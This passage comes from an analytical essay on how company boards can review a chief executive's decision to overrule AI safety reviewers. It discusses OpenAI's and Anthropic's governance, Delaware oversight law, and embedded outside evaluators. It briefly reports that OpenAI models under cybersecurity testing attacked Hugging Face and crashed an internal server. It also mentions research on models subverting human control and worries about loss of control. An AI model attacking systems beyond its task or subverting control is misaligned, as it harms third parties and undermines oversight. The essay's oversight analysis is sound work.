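The best-supported objection is that records become a ritual. Patil and colleagues describe how employees can follow accepted procedures and then use them to excuse poor results. An outside check may not catch this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the review does not focus on whether the outcomes were good. Such a reviewer would notice a missing memo more readily than one that lacks substance. AI models have made the problem worse because they can answer every objection fluently in seconds, so a long, polished memo is no longer evidence that anyone thought hard.

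Overrules should be rare enough that people can read each memo properly. A company could ask two outsiders to grade each memo independently, as in the antibiotics protocol, without telling them how the release turned out. They would check whether the memo answers the reviewers' strongest objection and whether any result could prove the leader wrong. But if nobody with power reads the grades either, grading only adds a step, and the objection that the memos are a ritual still holds.

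The objection that writing a record causes delay is weaker. Suppose a flaw lets 48 attacks a day through and engineers have a repair that the reviewers haven't finished testing. Two attacks would get through during an hour spent writing a memo, compared with 336 during a week spent waiting for the tests. The chief executive should write the memo and release the repair that afternoon. In a real emergency, a few lines giving the decision, the main objection, the risk and an expiry time would be enough at first, with the full record due within three days. Because product teams tend to believe their own launches are urgent, the company would have to limit this shortcut to changes that reduce an existing danger.

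A well-written record can make a reckless decision look respectable. Directors may trust a memo full of probabilities more than they should, given that the chief executive more or less guessed that there would be two attackers. Writing the memo may also make the chief executive more confident, since people who have already made up their minds tend to collect arguments for their side.

A complete memo can make a bad judgement look respectable without improving it. A company can make this harder by starting each memo with the results of the leader's earlier predictions. If the chief executive expected two attackers in March and the company suspended nine accounts, the directors should read that before they consider the estimate for June.

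## Whether boards can review an overrule

A careful memo accepting a risk achieves little unless someone who could stop the release reads it. To review an overrule meaningfully, directors have to learn of it while they can still undo it and see the reviewers' own file. They also have to understand the file well enough to form a view, and be able to act on that view without consequences too severe for them to accept. If any of these conditions is missing, directors can still meet, ask questions and record their approval without having meaningfully reviewed the decision.

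### Hearing of the overrule in time

Plover's chief executive signed the overrule on Monday, and the chair of the board's safety committee opened the file that morning, three days before the release. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework guarantees directors that much time. OpenAI's directors have to ask for the papers, and Anthropic's usually get them after the decision.

OpenAI's practice seems better than its framework. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become an independent board committee. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for "major" releases, and it could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since testified about requests for data "prior to final review", so the SSC apparently sees important models before customers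 do. But the commitment to brief the committee covers only "major" releases. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and outsiders don't know whether the committee heard about it beforehand.

A committee that reviews launches can also miss decisions that come earlier. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, traces the weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time. No release was pending, so a rule requiring notice when a leader overrules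 a safety review to release a model would not have helped.

### Seeing the reviewers' own file

A briefing from company leaders is a poor substitute for the file, because the person giving it may be the one whose decision is under review. According to Keach Hagey, Altman misinformed OpenAI's directors in 2022 about what the joint safety board had approved.

Kolter's rights to information come from an agreement OpenAI made in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about AI safety.

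This gives him the same access as the corporation's directors, but no more. If management never sends those directors the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) objection to a release, the clause gives Kolter no right to it either. He would have to rely on the SSC's power to demand reports, or on the "regular engagement" with safety staff that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024. An employee might mention the objection in one of those conversations, but that is too uncertain to rely on. Anthropic's rule is better here because it requires staff criticism to accompany each Risk Report.

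### Understanding it

Altman was a member of the SSC when OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024. He was not on the independent version, whose four members were Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. They brought useful experience of security, law and running a company, but only Kolter was an academic specialist in machine learning.

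Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views is unlikely to approve a memo just because it looks professional.

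The members still do this part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. But the California agreement requires the corporation to provide, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit board's view prevails. If the SSC has no analysts of its own, the directors can probably get some under this provision.

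Directors will need help if they try to examine every release. Reading a file like Plover's, questioning the reviewers and meeting to decide might take each director six hours. At two releases a week, that is 12 hours a week for people with other jobs. But if the reviewers oppose one release in twenty, the committee would have about five overrules a year to consider, or roughly 30 hours' work for each director. It makes sense for directors to spend most of their time on the overrules and sample a few releases that the reviewers approved, because otherwise a chief executive could keep a decision away from them by persuading the reviewers to soften their advice.

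The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can get some expertise by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, but the review would rarely arrive in time for a launch only days away.

### Stopping a release, and what that costs

On paper, the SSC's powers are strong. The California agreement calls for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The SSC can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Delaware News (2025) set out the same power in announcing that state's conditions. In these decisions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not what shareholders would earn.

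An approval right is stronger than the power to reverse a decision in OpenAI's framework, because the company must get approval before it acts. The scope of the right is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" action. A chief executive might argue that moving a launch forward by a week is a commercial matter, even if the reviewers lose a week of testing.

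The committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data also delayed other models, and Kolter said the company hadn't pushed back. This is the best public evidence that an AI company's board can slow a release. Kolter testified under oath, though as a witness called by OpenAI. The public doesn't know which models he meant or whether the SAG had supported their release. If the SAG had advised waiting and the chief executive had wanted to go ahead, the committee reversed an overrule, but if both had agreed to launch, the committee was more cautious than the reviewers.

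Delaying one model is also much less disruptive than dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Directors who can only approve of a chief executive or dismiss one will put up with many bad decisions before they act, but they are more likely to use a power to delay a release by three weeks.

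The directors' positions may make even that harder. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Altman sat on both, and the two newest directors ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The California agreement required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October. Christiano wrote about joining the nonprofit's board and did not mention the corporation's, so he may fill that role.

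Anthropic divides control between the LTBT and its founders, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock-market filing. The LTBT's trustees, who cannot directly hold Anthropic shares, elect most of the directors. The seven founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

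Investors therefore can't outvote the founders. This protects a cautious chief executive from investors who are furious about a delayed launch, but it also prevents investors from blocking a launch they think is reckless. The trustees have more leverage, but they can only use it by replacing directors, which takes far longer than releasing a model. The company can also amend the trust's powers.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability, and thinks the burden would be relatively small. This would fix the timing, since directors would see the staff's criticisms before the launch. Anthropic now requires such approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in its argument, and the change would extend it to every model above that level. The drawback is that directors who approve 30 models in a row may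 stop reading the files. The trustees could discourage this by publishing how often the board had asked for changes, in a commentary like the one from the trust that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

### How often directors disagree with a chief executive

Boards in general rarely refuse a chief executive. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The directors disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent, and took some initiative of their own on about another 8 percent.

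The boards look less like a rubber stamp when the count is by meeting. In 63 percent of meetings, the directors did at least one of these things. Disagreement may also be rare because chief executives drop proposals they expect to lose, or settle the argument before the meeting. Minutes contain only what the company secretary chose to write down. The sample is also small and unusual, covering eleven partly state-owned companies in one country, and none of them was deciding whether to release an AI model.

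As a rough comparison, suppose the SSC had considered 20 releases by the time Kolter testified, and objected as rarely as the Israeli directors did. It would have had about a 9 percent chance of requesting two or more delays. With 40 releases, the chance would be about 26 percent. The SSC's two requests are therefore mild evidence that it is more active than an ordinary board. It should be more active, because releasing a powerful model is a bigger decision than most items on a company's agenda.

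Management offered the directors in the study only one option on 99 percent of issues, which may be the study's most useful finding for an overrule. People find it hard to reject the only plan they are given, particularly if they see the business once a month. When an overrule comes with the reviewers' file, the directors have a second plan to consider, such as Heron's six weeks of repairs. A director who prefers that plan can side with one group of the company's experts against another, without having to invent an alternative or accuse anyone of recklessness.

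Sceptics of board review have good reason to worry that boards usually get their information and staff from the executive under review. Their claim that directors never act is weaker, since OpenAI's SSC did. On the public evidence, the SSC is a real check on the launches it hears about, but possibly a weak one on what the company does with models before launch. Outsiders know less about Anthropic's board, whose members haven't had to answer similar questions in court.

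### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, especially about breaches of the law. Under later rulings, directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

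These suits usually fail. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and they must offer specific facts suggesting it before they can question anyone under oath. Courts also apply the duty mainly to lawbreaking and are reluctant to punish directors for taking a business risk that turned out badly.

The exceptions involved companies whose central product could kill people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and its minutes did not show that directors had discussed the reports. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. In 2021, the Court of Chancery also let a case by Boeing shareholders proceed, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee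 responsible for aircraft safety, and according to the complaint it had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if nobody on the board was responsible for overseeing the danger of its models. The SSC protects OpenAI's directors against a claim that they had no such oversight, but they would be more exposed to a claim that they received a warning and did nothing.

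A written overrule is an unusually clear warning. Once Plover's memo reaches her, a director can't claim she wasn't told that the reviewers put the chance of severe harm at 1 in 30. Shareholders with a proper purpose can often inspect minutes and the papers that went to the board, so they can find the memo more easily than an email between two managers. A director who would rather not receive the memo takes a risk too, because under the Blue Bell ruling directors can breach their duty by having no way to hear about the company's main danger.

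A director doesn't have to be right to protect herself from liability. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against McDonald's directors over sexual harassment at the company. The directors had known about the problem but had responded to it, for instance by hiring consultants and revising company policies. Plover's directors would also be fairly safe if they read the file, questioned both sides and recorded their reasons for letting the release go ahead. This gives directors a useful incentive to pay attention, but it won't stop an attentive board from making a terrible decision.

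In an earlier ruling in the McDonald's case, the court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upward. An officer in charge of safety who learns that a colleague has cut a review short may therefore have a legal duty to tell the board or the chief executive.

The Delaware cases are more useful against a bypass than an overrule. Since SB 53 took effect, a large developer that skips a review its framework requires is probably breaking California law, and directors who knowingly allow this come close to acting in bad faith as the courts define it. A lawful overrule looks more like a business risk. If shareholders win, the money goes to the company rather than to the people the model harmed.

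California's Attorney General can challenge an overrule at OpenAI more directly. Disputes over the 2025 agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, so the state could argue there that OpenAI had ignored the SSC's powers. It would not first have to prove that any director acted in bad faith.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

Directors who doubt a chief executive's account could ask someone who has seen the evidence and has no stake in the launch. Until the autumn of 2026, hardly anyone outside the companies had seen it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive "employee-like access". It compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The team publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions.

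In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it disagreed with the company on an important point, because it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date it was assessing. The review could still change the next Risk Report, but it came much too late to affect a decision made in July.

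Redactions have already caused a dispute over a related METR report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A committee of British MPs asked for the full version, and on December 4 Anthropic refused because the missing parts could help competitors. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair wrote back the same day asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His request is reasonable because a committee can read a document without publishing it, as British committees do with confidential ministerial directions.

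OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, on a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

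Transluce's terms are better for a board than this suggests. The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models. Transluce can also take a complaint directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it. The directors therefore get a technical account that the chief executive hasn't edited, which a leadership briefing can't give them.

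Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. One limit would be especially important if Apollo learned of an overrule. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Unless Apollo established it independently, Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

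Apollo's right to discuss its limits has already proved useful. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the SSC heard about the dispute within weeks of the pilot's announcement, at least through news reports.

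Another weakness is that AI companies may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

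By the companies' descriptions, the assessors in these projects mostly study models, tests and training. Nobody is specifically assigned to check whether a leader followed the reviewers' advice. That check would be a small addition. An assessor could compare the SAG's recommendation with the final decision for each release and send the SSC a one-page list of the differences.

### Frequent releases and irreversible ones

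When a model runs on the company's own servers, directors can often wait until after the launch to review an overrule. If the harm from a bad release would build up evenly over a year, a board that withdraws the model after three days prevents about 99 percent of it. A company that releases something every few days would struggle to work any other way, because waiting for a committee each time would delay repairs as well as new products.

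Frequent releases create a different problem because small risks add up. Plover's chief executive accepted a risk of about 1 in 300. Ten such decisions in a year, if the risks are independent, carry a combined risk of about 1 in 30. Directors who read each memo separately might approve all ten without noticing that they would have refused the total risk at the start of the year. A running total at the top of each file would show them the combined risk and take a minute to add.

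Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for approval in advance, because a board can't get the copies back. OpenAI's leaders understood this in July 2025, when Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, then a head of research, as writing, "This one can't be deprecated." Altman announced the delay himself, and it isn't public whether this was one of the delays the SSC had requested. OpenAI published the weights that August. A chief executive should need the directors' consent before overruling the reviewers on a release like this, even if the directors are busy.

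Some decisions about unreleased models are just as hard to undo. The July attack reached Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models involved. Christiano mainly worries that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve very quickly, which could happen entirely inside a company. Switching off public access wouldn't reverse that. If reviewers advise against a training run that could lead to this and the chief executive wants to start it anyway, the directors need the file before the run begins.
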